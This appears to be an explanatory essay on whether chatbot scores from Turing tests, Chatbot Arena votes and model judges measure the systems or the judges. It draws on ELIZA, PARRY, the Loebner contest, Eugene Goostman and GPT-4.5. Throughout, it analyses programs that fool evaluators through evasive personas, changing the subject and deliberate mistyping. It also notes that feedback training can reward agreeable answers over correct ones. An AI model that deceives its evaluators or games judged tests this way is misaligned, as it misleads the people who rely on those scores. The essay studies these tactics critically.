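# Do Chatbots' Test Scores Measure the Systems or the People Judging Them?

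## How a judge's verdict becomes a score

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary written language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which produce text using statistical patterns in enormous collections of human writing. Researchers and companies measure how well chatbots perform in two broad ways. They can check the work, for instance by running code that a chatbot has written, or they can ask a judge. The judge, whose verdict becomes the score, may be an interrogator, a paid rater, a member of the public casting a vote or another language model.

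A judge's verdict leaves some doubt about whether it measured the system or the judge. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators exchanged text messages for up to five minutes with two strangers at once, one a person and the other a machine, and then said which was the person. One of the machines was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model given a persona prompt, which in this case was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who uses slang. The interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games. That result could mean that the model was good at seeming human, since it beat real people at it, or that the interrogators judged badly, since they mostly chose a machine over a real person.

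Votes raise the same doubt. When someone puts a question to two chatbots and votes for the longer answer with the neater headings, that answer may be better or may only look better. Critics have raised this doubt since 1966, when some users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding.

Capability is what a system can do, as shown by whether its work is correct or serves its purpose, whatever impression it makes. Judge susceptibility is the tendency of a judge's verdict to change with features that do not improve the work. Applying these terms to the Turing test takes some care, because the machine's whole task there is to seem human, and slang helps with that. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. The dispute is over whether a win shows anything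 more, such as intelligence.

### The forms of the Turing test

The test goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one. He started from a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

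That criterion compares two error rates and sets no fixed percentage. If men fooled interrogators in 40% of games, a machine would have to fool them in about 40% too. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, argues that the man-and-woman game is therefore part of how the test is scored, and that commentators who treat it as a distraction have misread it.

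The three-party version that most researchers now regard as standard drops the man and the woman. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and has to name one of them as the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator names the machine, so a win rate of 73% means that interrogators correctly identified the person in only 27% of games. At 50%, interrogators do no better than if they had guessed at random.

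Bored interrogators who guessed at random would also produce a score of 50%. To check for this, Jones and Bergen ran ELIZA in the same game. It won 23% of the time, so the interrogators were attentive enough to catch a weak program. The 73% is harder to explain, because interrogators who could not tell the two witnesses apart should have ended up near 50%. These interrogators were responding to some real difference, but they usually took the machine for the person. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and that a machine can fit the idea of a person better than an actual person does. If they are right, the score depends on the judges' expectations as well as on the model.

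In the two-party form, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. A score of 50% is not a special threshold here. A trusting interrogator might call every witness human and give every machine a perfect score, while a suspicious one might call every witness a machine and give them all zero. Turing anticipated suspicious interrogators in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with Max Newman, Richard Braithwaite and Geoffrey Jefferson. He described a jury whose members question one hidden witness at a time, with the machine passing if a "considerable proportion" of them take it for a man. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the test, he also worried that jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. A two-party score therefore means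 little unless we know how often the same judges call real people human.

Everyday use of chatbots resembles the two-party form, though nobody scores it. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) treats ordinary users as unwitting judges and separates the credulous, who chat amiably and take the replies at face value, from the incredulous, who know the field and probe for weaknesses. The same system can pass with credulous users and fail with incredulous ones.

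### Turing's prediction and the 30% pass mark

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers could play the game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine.

Turing's forecast implies that the interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time, which led to the idea that a machine passes by fooling 30% of its judges. Turing's paper sets no such pass mark. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time does much better than chance, so the forecast describes a machine that people can usually spot. A later remark fits this reading. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recalls that Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He could have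 grown more pessimistic in two years, but the simpler explanation is that he never thought of 30% as success.

The most public use of the pass mark was in a University of Reading press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). It stated as the rule that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. It then announced that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed by convincing ten of 30 judges, or 33%. Nine judges would have been exactly 30%, which is a fail. With so few verdicts, sampling error alone leaves the true rate anywhere between about 19% and 51%.

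Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that Turing never set a 30% boundary and that the figure was his guess about the year 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also distinguishes the test, in which the percentage, time limit and number of exchanges can vary, from Turing's prediction, which fixed them. If 30% were the pass mark, a program called PC Therapist would already have passed by 2014, because it fooled half its judges in a small contest in 1991.

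There is still no agreed way to score the game. Some accounts treat Turing's 30% forecast as the pass mark, others require the machine to do better than chance, and others return to the comparison with the man and the woman. The choice matters to the dispute about judges because a machine can pass 30% by fooling a lenient minority while everyone else sees through it, whereas passing 50% against real people is much harder.

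### Ratings, votes and the Bradley-Terry formula

In most judged tests, people assess how good an answer is rather than who is human. A rater can give each answer a mark, say from one to five, but one rater's three may be another's four. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that avoids this problem by collecting only comparisons. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. If neither stands out, the visitor can keep chatting, declare a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Between April 2023 and January 2024, it collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

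A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, since no two models face quite the same opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each system a single number, its rating, and predicts the outcome of any pairing from the difference between two ratings. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of systems A and B, then on the scale that leaderboards commonly use

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

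If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91. A should then win roughly 91% of the votes between the two, which is odds of ten to one. If their ratings are equal, each should win 50%.

A computer finds the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable. The formula also predicts results for pairs of systems that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, it predicts odds of a little over three to one in each pairing, and of ten to one for A against C. This works only to the extent that one number can sum up a system, so it works less well for a model that wins on poetry and loses on programming.

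Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every system's rating would change no prediction, so each leaderboard uses its own baseline. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) sets the average at 1000 in its analysis of Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. A rating of 1100 there can't be compared directly with a rating of 1100 on another leaderboard.

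The formula also does not account for why a judge preferred an answer, so a vote for an accurate answer raises the rating as much as a vote for a flattering one. Zilinskas and colleagues say that such rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. Some leaderboards try to correct for this with style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena has become a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. LMArena's published ranking code fits the Bradley-Terry model with an optional adjustment of this kind. Arena lists a publicly available model only after it has at least 1,000 votes.

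### Model judges and checked results

Human judges are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model instead. The model reads the request and the answers, then marks them or picks a winner, and the tester can feed its choices into the same formula. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes one such test, GDPval-AA, which requires systems to produce finished files for 220 office-style tasks. An earlier version used a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the results two at a time. The current version uses a panel of judges and fixes one reference model's rating at 1600. A model judge does not get tired, but it may still be influenced by an answer's length or confident tone.

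A checked result needs no judge in this sense, because a procedure settles it without relying on anyone's impressions. A tester can compare multiple-choice answers with an answer key or run code on prepared cases. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how elegantly it is written.

Chiang and colleagues give several reasons for using judges. Tests with fixed answers leave out the open-ended requests that people really make, the test questions can leak into the next model's training text, and many complex tasks have no definitive answer. For example, no procedure can verify that a letter of condolence is good. The two kinds of test therefore overlap only in part. The tasks in the overlap, where someone has both collected verdicts and checked the work, best show how far judges go wrong.

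### Training on human feedback

Judges also shape the systems they score. In training on human feedback, a developer shows people pairs of answers and records which they prefer. The developer usually then builds a second model that predicts those preferences, and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with this predictor. The kinds of answers raters prefer become more common, whether they are correct or merely agreeable. Testing and training can also overlap. Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on its site, to help them improve those models.

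### Three claims about susceptibility

People who say that chatbots' scores reflect the judges may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The strongest claim is that a chatbot's success reflects only how susceptible its judges are. If that were right, judged scores would bear no relation to checked results, and a crude program with the right manner would score as well as a sophisticated one. The claim is easy to test because it asserts so much. A reliable match between the answers judges prefer and the correct answers would refute it.

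A more modest claim is that a system's work may be good, but judges' susceptibility raises its score above what the work deserves. The useful evidence comes from keeping the substance of an answer fixed, changing its manner and measuring how far the verdict moves. The effect on the score also depends on the form of the test. If bold type and flattery helped every chatbot equally, a Bradley-Terry ranking would not reveal the inflation, but the order of the systems would still be right, because only the differences between their scores count. In a three-party Turing test, the machine competes against a person who gets no such help, so the same inflation would raise the machine's win rate. Evidence that voters like headings shows that headings win votes, but it does not establish the bolder claim that nothing else does.

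The remaining claim is that susceptibility limits what we can infer from judged tests. This can be true even when a score is accurate. Suppose voters with no medical training compare two chatbots' answers to medical questions. They might choose the correct answer nine times in ten, but the votes alone couldn't show that, so somebody would have to check the answers. How much this matters depends on the request. When a voter asks for a joke, the purpose is to make that voter laugh, so the vote measures the chatbot's success about as directly as possible.

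## The view that the tests measure the judges

The claim that a chatbot's success shows only how easily people are fooled comes from people who saw chatbots fool others. Between the 1960s and 2014, several very simple programs persuaded some of their users or judges that they were human, or at least that they understood what they read. The programmer who wrote the first of these programs was the first to warn about this effect, and a referee at a later contest wrote a detailed account of how such programs succeed.

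### How ELIZA works

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program had 411 lines of code, according to Software Heritage's exhibition page *ELIZA*. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the program typed a reply. A separate list of keywords and rules, called a script, determined the replies. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking largely by turning their own statements into questions.

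Weizenbaum (1966) shows how his program ELIZA responds to the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". One of the rules attached to that keyword looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence fits, so the program splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It discards the first part, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", keeps "hate" and puts a stock phrase in front. The reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means, so the same rule would turn "It seems that you blork me" into "What makes you think I blork you".

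A few refinements make the replies less mechanical. Keywords have ranks, so when a user types that everybody laughed at them, the program can respond to "everybody" and ask who in particular they are thinking of. It rotates through the replies attached to each rule to avoid repeating itself. If it finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 contained about 50 keywords.

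Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who studied the recovered source code, argue that ELIZA was more sophisticated software than its reputation suggests. They may well be right about its design, but the DOCTOR script still worked by matching words, with a few of Weizenbaum's guesses about people built in, such as that "everybody" usually means somebody specific.

Making the program a therapist was at least as clever as its rules. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", you assume the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum chose the role because it lets one party seem to know almost nothing about the world. He noticed that users then credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves.

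### What ELIZA's users believed

Weizenbaum reported, without giving numbers, that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this a striking form of Turing's test. He said the program showed how easily a machine can create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgement, and that this was dangerous. He thought a real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what someone said. ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed, so it had little to draw conclusions from.

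Weizenbaum (1967) told the well-known story of his secretary in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book, quoted in *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024), he drew the much stronger conclusion that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers named this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because its replies resemble a person's.

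The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion. She did not say that ELIZA was human or that it understood her. Anyone typing something personal might want their employer to stop reading it. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he was looking over her shoulder. In that version he asked her to try the program, whereas in 1967 he wrote that she had asked him.

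In Weizenbaum's famous sample dialogue, a young woman talks about her boyfriend and her father. Berry and Ciston compared the published text with earlier versions in MIT's archives and found that someone had edited it by hand. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. His users also had instructions to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and never step out of that role. When they did step out, Weizenbaum wrote, the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly.

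These details make ELIZA look less impressive, which strengthens the case against relying on judges' impressions. The program needed users to cooperate, and they did. Weizenbaum pointed out to his own readers that even people who only read the printed dialogue tend to see a conversation that develops, although nearly every reply responds only to the line immediately before.

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret what a machine tells them, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper sketches an experiment that would have measured the people using ELIZA. Researchers would tell them that a human at another keyboard was writing the replies, then make ELIZA worse in controlled steps to find the point where they stopped believing this.

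### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby ran a more formal test. In 1972, at Stanford University, he built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. It was more elaborate than ELIZA and included a crude model of the patient's beliefs. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype. Colby's team then gave transcripts to another 33 psychiatrists and asked them which came from the program. They were right 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

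The study included only three patients, one of whom took part six times. But its judges were specialists in the condition the program was imitating, so naivety is an unlikely explanation for the result. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, gives the usual explanation, which is that paranoid patients often ignore questions and change the subject abruptly. Irrelevant replies, which would normally give a program away, were therefore what a psychiatrist would expect from a patient.

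Weizenbaum answered with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all", and said it needed only an ordinary typewriter, not a computer. The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but its logic is sound. A switched-off machine could pass such a test if the testers chose a patient who never replied, and nobody would conclude that the machine had modelled the patient's mind.

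Shieber named the strategy "PARRY's finesse". The programmer picks a character whose normal behaviour resembles the program's failures, so the failures stop counting against it. ELIZA's therapist character was a mild example. A psychiatrist who found PARRY's evasions typical of paranoia was reading them correctly. The finesse works even on judges who aren't especially gullible, because it removes the evidence a careful judge would use.

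### The 1991 Loebner contest

Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, had refereed at the first contest for the Loebner Prize, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The organisers billed it as the first real Turing test. They knew no program of the time could pass an open one, so they made the test easier. Each witness had one topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The rules banned "trickery or guile" and required the judges to respond as they would to another person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that restricted questioning leads people to overestimate programs.

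The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computing. They talked to six programs and two people. The organisers had planned on four people, but some of the rented computers failed. The resulting delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

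Judges mistook a program for a human eight times. Five of the ten judges made this mistake with the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Two made it with a program by Colby that discussed unhappy relationships, and one with a program that posed as a seven-year-old. The other three programs fooled nobody. By Shieber's count, three judges took Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine, though Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, put the number at two. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

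The judges in the contest did better than critics sometimes imply. Ten judges each assessed six programs, and 52 of their 60 verdicts were correct. On average, they ranked both people above every program. That is a respectable performance for untrained judges who were in a hurry and were not allowed to ask awkward questions.

The pattern of their mistakes is better evidence for the critics. Six of the eight went to a whimsical talker and a small child, two characters from whom people expect some nonsense. Shieber says that whimsical conversation is a style and hardly a topic. When Weintraub's program failed to make sense, its replies still counted as whimsical, and when it happened to print something apt, a judge could count that in its favour. Clay lost votes because she knew her subject. A test that can produce these results is responding to something other than capability.

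The scoring may have produced one or two of the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human. Once only two people remained, any judge who classed one of them as a machine had to class at least one program as human. Epstein accepted that this could have forced a mistake in two cases.

The ban on trickery probably did more to protect the programs. At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both. Weintraub couldn't immediately think of a permitted way to expose his program, although computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people.

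Epstein concluded from the contest that the field had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber thought the contest could not show whether the field had progressed. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, whose first winner wears big springs on his shoes. Every later entrant builds bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers announce that flight has made no progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has spent some of that time studying anatomy and birds. If Shieber is right, a contest like this can reward tricks and miss real progress, so its results are weak evidence for or against a system's capability.

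### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, the program that the University of Reading said had passed in 2014, used the same tactic. It posed as a boy from Odessa, Ukraine, writing in a second language, so his age and nationality excused the gaps in his knowledge and his imperfect English. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was one of the 30 judges, says in Communications of the ACM that its developers had put more effort than their competitors into a personality and a life story.

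*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), written by two of the organisers, reproduces one of the ten conversations that produced the pass. The judge asked both witnesses how much they weighed. The human gave his weight. The program replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information nobody had asked for, which was a strange answer to a direct question. When asked about its qualifications, it refused to say. The human's answers were short and rather dull throughout.

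The judge, an expert on robotics, decided that both were human. The organisers had told the judges that every pair contained one person and one machine, so this verdict had to be wrong, but the score sheet allowed it. It also allowed "unsure", which Warwick and Shah count as a failure to identify the machine. Goostman's 33% is therefore not a win rate like GPT-4.5's 73%, and the two should not be compared.

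Warwick and Shah argue that they ran the test Turing described, since he gave figures only in his forecast and wanted a jury of non-experts. They are also impatient with people who chat to a program online, already knowing what it is, and then declare that it obviously isn't human. A judge in a real test has to work that out. They mention an Oxford philosophy professor who took part in nine tests with his students in 2008 and wrote that telling the machines from the people had been easy, although the group had been right in five of the nine.

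That is a fair criticism of anyone who feels sure they would never be fooled by a chatbot. It also suggests that people are bad at assessing their own judgment, which is close to what the critics had argued.

Critics disputed the 30% pass mark, and they also argued that the program had won by evasion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in The New Yorker in 2014 that the result showed how easily we can fool others. According to an account he cited of an earlier contest, the program changed the subject, asked questions or made a joke when it couldn't answer properly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. It replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. Aaronson knew he was talking to a program, but the question would have been just as useful to a judge who didn't know, since a 13-year-old boy from any country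 would know the answer.

Judges who asked good questions did catch the programs. Mols identified one of the chatbots partly because it referred to "my makers" and produced long answers too fast for a human typist. Other judges had little chance to ask such questions because the five minutes covered both witnesses. One judge estimated that he managed only four or five exchanges with each.

Warwick and Shah were closer to their critics than the publicity suggested. They defended the pass but conceded the critics' main objection, that passing the test has no relationship with human-like intelligence. They say it shows only that a machine can hold a short conversation well enough to fool a group of people.

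### The argument in premises

The case that these episodes support can be set out as follows.

1. People readily see understanding, or a human author, in text that resembles conversation.
2. A judge can catch a machine only by asking the right questions, and time limits, rules and a well-chosen character can all stop that from happening.
3. A favourable verdict therefore has two possible explanations. Either the machine has the ability in question, or the judge did not ask the questions that would have shown that it lacks it.
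4. The programs that won favourable verdicts were too simple to have the ability.
5. So their success came from the judges.

Those who hold this view then extend the conclusion from these programs to judged tests in general.

Ned Block, a philosopher at MIT and a referee in the judges' room at the 1991 contest, objected to the Turing test on roughly the grounds of the first two premises. He argued in 1990 that it is a very poor test of intelligence because it relies entirely on the ability to fool people. The quality of the judges is central to this objection, because anything that makes people easier to fool will raise a machine's score without changing the machine. Block had also contributed to an older argument that outward behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent. That argument would apply even if every judge were excellent, so it doesn't support the claim that the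 scores measure judges.

The third premise comes from *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, which the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford presented at a conference in 1995. Psychology students learn early on not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, because the experimenters may simply not have looked hard enough. The Turing test has this design. Hayes and Ford conclude that if a judge finds no difference between the person and the machine, either the machine's intelligence is real or the judge wasn't clever enough to ask telling questions. To know which, we would need to know which questions are telling, and then we would already have the criterion of intelligence that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

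Their example comes from Turing's original man-and-woman game. Studies of American speech had found that women tended to use a wider range of colour words, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where men would say red. A judge who didn't know this might miss the clue. No one knows how many such differences remain to be discovered, so a player who passes this year might fail next year against a better-informed judge.

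Something like this happened with ELIZA. When it was new, some people found its conversation quite human. Hayes and Ford point out that by 1991, the first hint of an ELIZA-like reply was enough to expose many of the programs at the Loebner contest. The technique had hardly changed, but more people recognised it. Hayes and Ford also object that the test encourages programmers to build what they call "an artificial con artist". Weintraub's winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed.

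The point about finding nothing is weaker when the judges have searched thoroughly. If a hundred well-prepared interrogators each spent a day trying to expose a machine and failed, carelessness would be a poor explanation. The contests of 1991 and 2014 were far less thorough. Judges had a few minutes with each witness, and in 1991 they were barred from asking the questions most likely to expose a machine. Hayes and Ford's second explanation is plausible for those contests, and what people could see of the programs makes it more so.

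### Marcus's restatement for language models

After Jones and Bergen reported GPT-4.5's win, Marcus applied the same argument to language models. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he says the test measures human gullibility rather than intelligence. He argues that ELIZA, Goostman and GPT-4.5 all exploit our tendency to attribute too much intelligence to anything that copies human mannerisms. He sees the persona prompt, with its slangy young introvert, as a similar trick. He accepts that current systems are better than the older ones, but doubts that a few minutes with untrained judges can show how much better. He thinks a trained judge with several hours would be much harder to fool.

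The comparison with Goostman is only partly convincing. Goostman's age and nationality hid things that the program could not do. An introvert's short replies might hide a language model's weaknesses too, but the model also has to hide abilities, so that it doesn't seem to know too much or write too well. That impression lost Clay her votes in 1991. Hayes and Ford's argument also doesn't fit the 73% result very neatly, because the interrogators did notice a difference and misread it, which supports the first premise better than the third.

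The first three premises are about people and how the tests work, so they don't depend on which machine is being judged. The fourth depends on the programs being simple. Anyone could read ELIZA's rules and see that it had no means of understanding a sentence about someone's father, so the understanding that users saw in it had to come from them. Nobody can determine what GPT-4.5 can do by reading its workings that way.

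Without the fourth premise, the argument shows that a win over a judge does not by itself establish capability. That is a useful warning, but to show that the win was due to gullibility, Marcus needs separate evidence that language models lack the abilities the judges credit them with. He says that they are still weak at reasoning, planning and common sense, and he proposes a test in which a system watches a new television programme and answers questions about it. Whether those claims are true depends on whether systems answer correctly, regardless of how many people they can fool.

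## The view that convincing a judge takes capability

Defenders of judged tests accept that ELIZA and Eugene Goostman fooled people, but argue that neither program faced a demanding test. Like a good examiner, a judge who can ask about anything and follows up on the answers should be hard to satisfy without real ability. Turing made this argument in 1950, before chatbots existed.

### Turing's oral examination

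Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery, said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that nobody can check whether other people think and feel either, so we adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. Examiners use oral examinations to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and Turing described these examinations as his game with the human rival left out.

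Turing imagined an examination in which the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness correctly answers that it wouldn't scan (the line would be a syllable short). A student could have memorised that, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The witness needs a different objection, and says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial old gentleman, reminds the witness of Christmas. "In a way", says the witness. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison.

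The witness has now agreed to something that seems to contradict its earlier answer. It replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Each question depends on the answer before it, so the witness could not have learned a set of replies in advance. ELIZA, which mostly responded to the latest line, would have failed by the second question. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would stop calling it "an easy contrivance".

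The comparison is weak because examiners know their subject, while Turing's forecast was about an "average interrogator". Someone who had never heard of metre would not catch a witness who said that "a spring day" scanned perfectly. Turing's example makes a good case for tests with knowledgeable judges and a weaker one for tests in which anyone can judge.

Rapaport also questions whether a witness's explanation is the real reason for its answer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked him how he knew this was an explanation and not more statistical parroting. He compares such answers to the reasons some split-brain patients invent for their own odd behaviour, and admits that the rest of us may do the same. A witness that can defend its answers has shown an ability, whether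 or not its explanations are the real reasons. The doubt matters more to a user who relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Dennett's unrestricted conversation

The idea that open conversation is especially hard for machines is much older than computers. Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that a machine might utter words but could never reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and Dennett credits him with anticipating the Turing test.

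Dennett made the fullest modern case in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay he published in 1985 and updated for a 2004 reprint. He thought people underestimated the difficulty of the test by orders of magnitude. One of his examples came from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". "They" refers to the group, but changing "advocated" to "feared" makes it refer to the committee. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees and demonstrators. Conversation on every subject is full of sentences like this, and the judge chooses the subjects, so a programmer who relied on tricks would need a separate trick for each.

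Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. If a judge could type any of a million messages at each turn, there would be 10¹²⁰ possible conversations after 20 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that anyone who uses this machine as an objection must mean the full table of replies and not some vague set of tricks. Nobody could build the full table, so any real program that survives long questioning must work out its replies by some more general method.

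Shieber, a harsh critic of the Loebner contest, explains the appeal of this view in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Suppose you have spent an hour talking to Pietro in perfect Italian, and a friend tells you that he isn't really fluent but only faking it to get a scholarship. The remark makes no sense, because speaking fluent Italian for an hour is what being fluent means. Supporters of the Turing test think intelligence is like this. The comparison also works for capability, but it works less well for consciousness or feeling, which Jefferson was asking about.

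The psychologist Robert French thought an unrestricted test was, if anything, too hard. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argues that a judge can ask questions that draw on the associations people build up over a lifetime, and that no computer without a human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test of this kind. A capable machine could therefore fail simply because it had never had a body. This is consistent with Turing's view, since he said only that a machine that does well can think, and allowed that a thinking machine might do badly.

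Dennett argues that programs fooled judges in the famous cases because someone had weakened the test. The psychiatrists who judged PARRY expected a paranoid patient to be evasive, and the rules of the 1991 Loebner contest protected the programs from awkward questions. In *Turing Tests*, a summary for a mailing list of AI researchers, Firschein (1986) reports Dennett's conclusion that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions are everywhere.

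Dennett's argument depends on the condition "if well used". Even when organisers lift every restriction, judges may be polite, hurried or short of ideas. A judge who spends five minutes on small talk learns only whether the witness can make small talk. Dennett later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and his argument covers only the second.

Dennett also saw how someone could beat a short test by preparing for it. His 1985 essay includes a joke test for great cities. A city is great if on any given day you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. The test works quite well because a city with all of these usually has much else besides. But the businessmen of Great Falls, Montana, could make their city pass by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and renting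 a cheap Rembrandt. The test is a good guide only while nobody is trying to make a city pass it, and chatbot developers do try to make their systems pass the tests they are given.

In the summary of the reprinted essay, Dennett still thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the test. Given GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, his defenders must either accept that the model has much of the broad competence he thought the test required or say that the interrogators didn't use the test well. The second answer is reasonable only if they say in advance what using it well would involve. Otherwise they could dismiss any machine's win by blaming the judges, as the critics do.

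### Proudfoot on the human rival

At a London meeting in October 2025 marking 75 years since Turing's paper, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because it is "incredibly easy to fool people". *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the speakers broadly agreed. Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing saw the problem and designed the game to deal with it.

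Proudfoot (2011), in *Anthropomorphism and AI*, asks how anyone can trust a demonstration of machine intelligence when even AI researchers slip so easily into make-believe. She calls this the forensic problem of anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they were people. Turing reported in 1948 that playing chess against a "paper machine", a person mechanically following written rules, gave him a definite feeling of playing against something alive.

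Proudfoot's later paper, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), explains how the game limits the habit of seeing a mind behind the words. If Turing had only wanted to measure a machine's abilities, he could have set it some problems. Instead he hid it, told it to deceive, and put a human beside it. Proudfoot says this set-up makes interrogators wary, because mistaking a machine for a person is embarrassing. It also supplies a control, since over enough games the habit should help the machine and the human equally.

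The evidence that judges are wary is weaker than she suggests, at least in the first Loebner contest. By Shieber's count, its judges misjudged people 15% of the time and programs 13% of the time, so they showed no clear preference for mistaking a person for a program, the less embarrassing error. In the three-party game, judges can't make that mistake alone, since anyone who takes the person for the machine must also take the machine for the person.

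The human control is a better idea, and it does cancel one kind of bias. If an interrogator sentimentally judges every witness to be a little more human, the gap between the two witnesses stays the same. But the control doesn't cancel a liking for a particular manner, such as slang, that a persona prompt gives only to the machine. It is therefore good protection against ELIZA, which benefited from people's general readiness to see understanding, but weaker protection against a system that can adopt whatever manner the judges expect.

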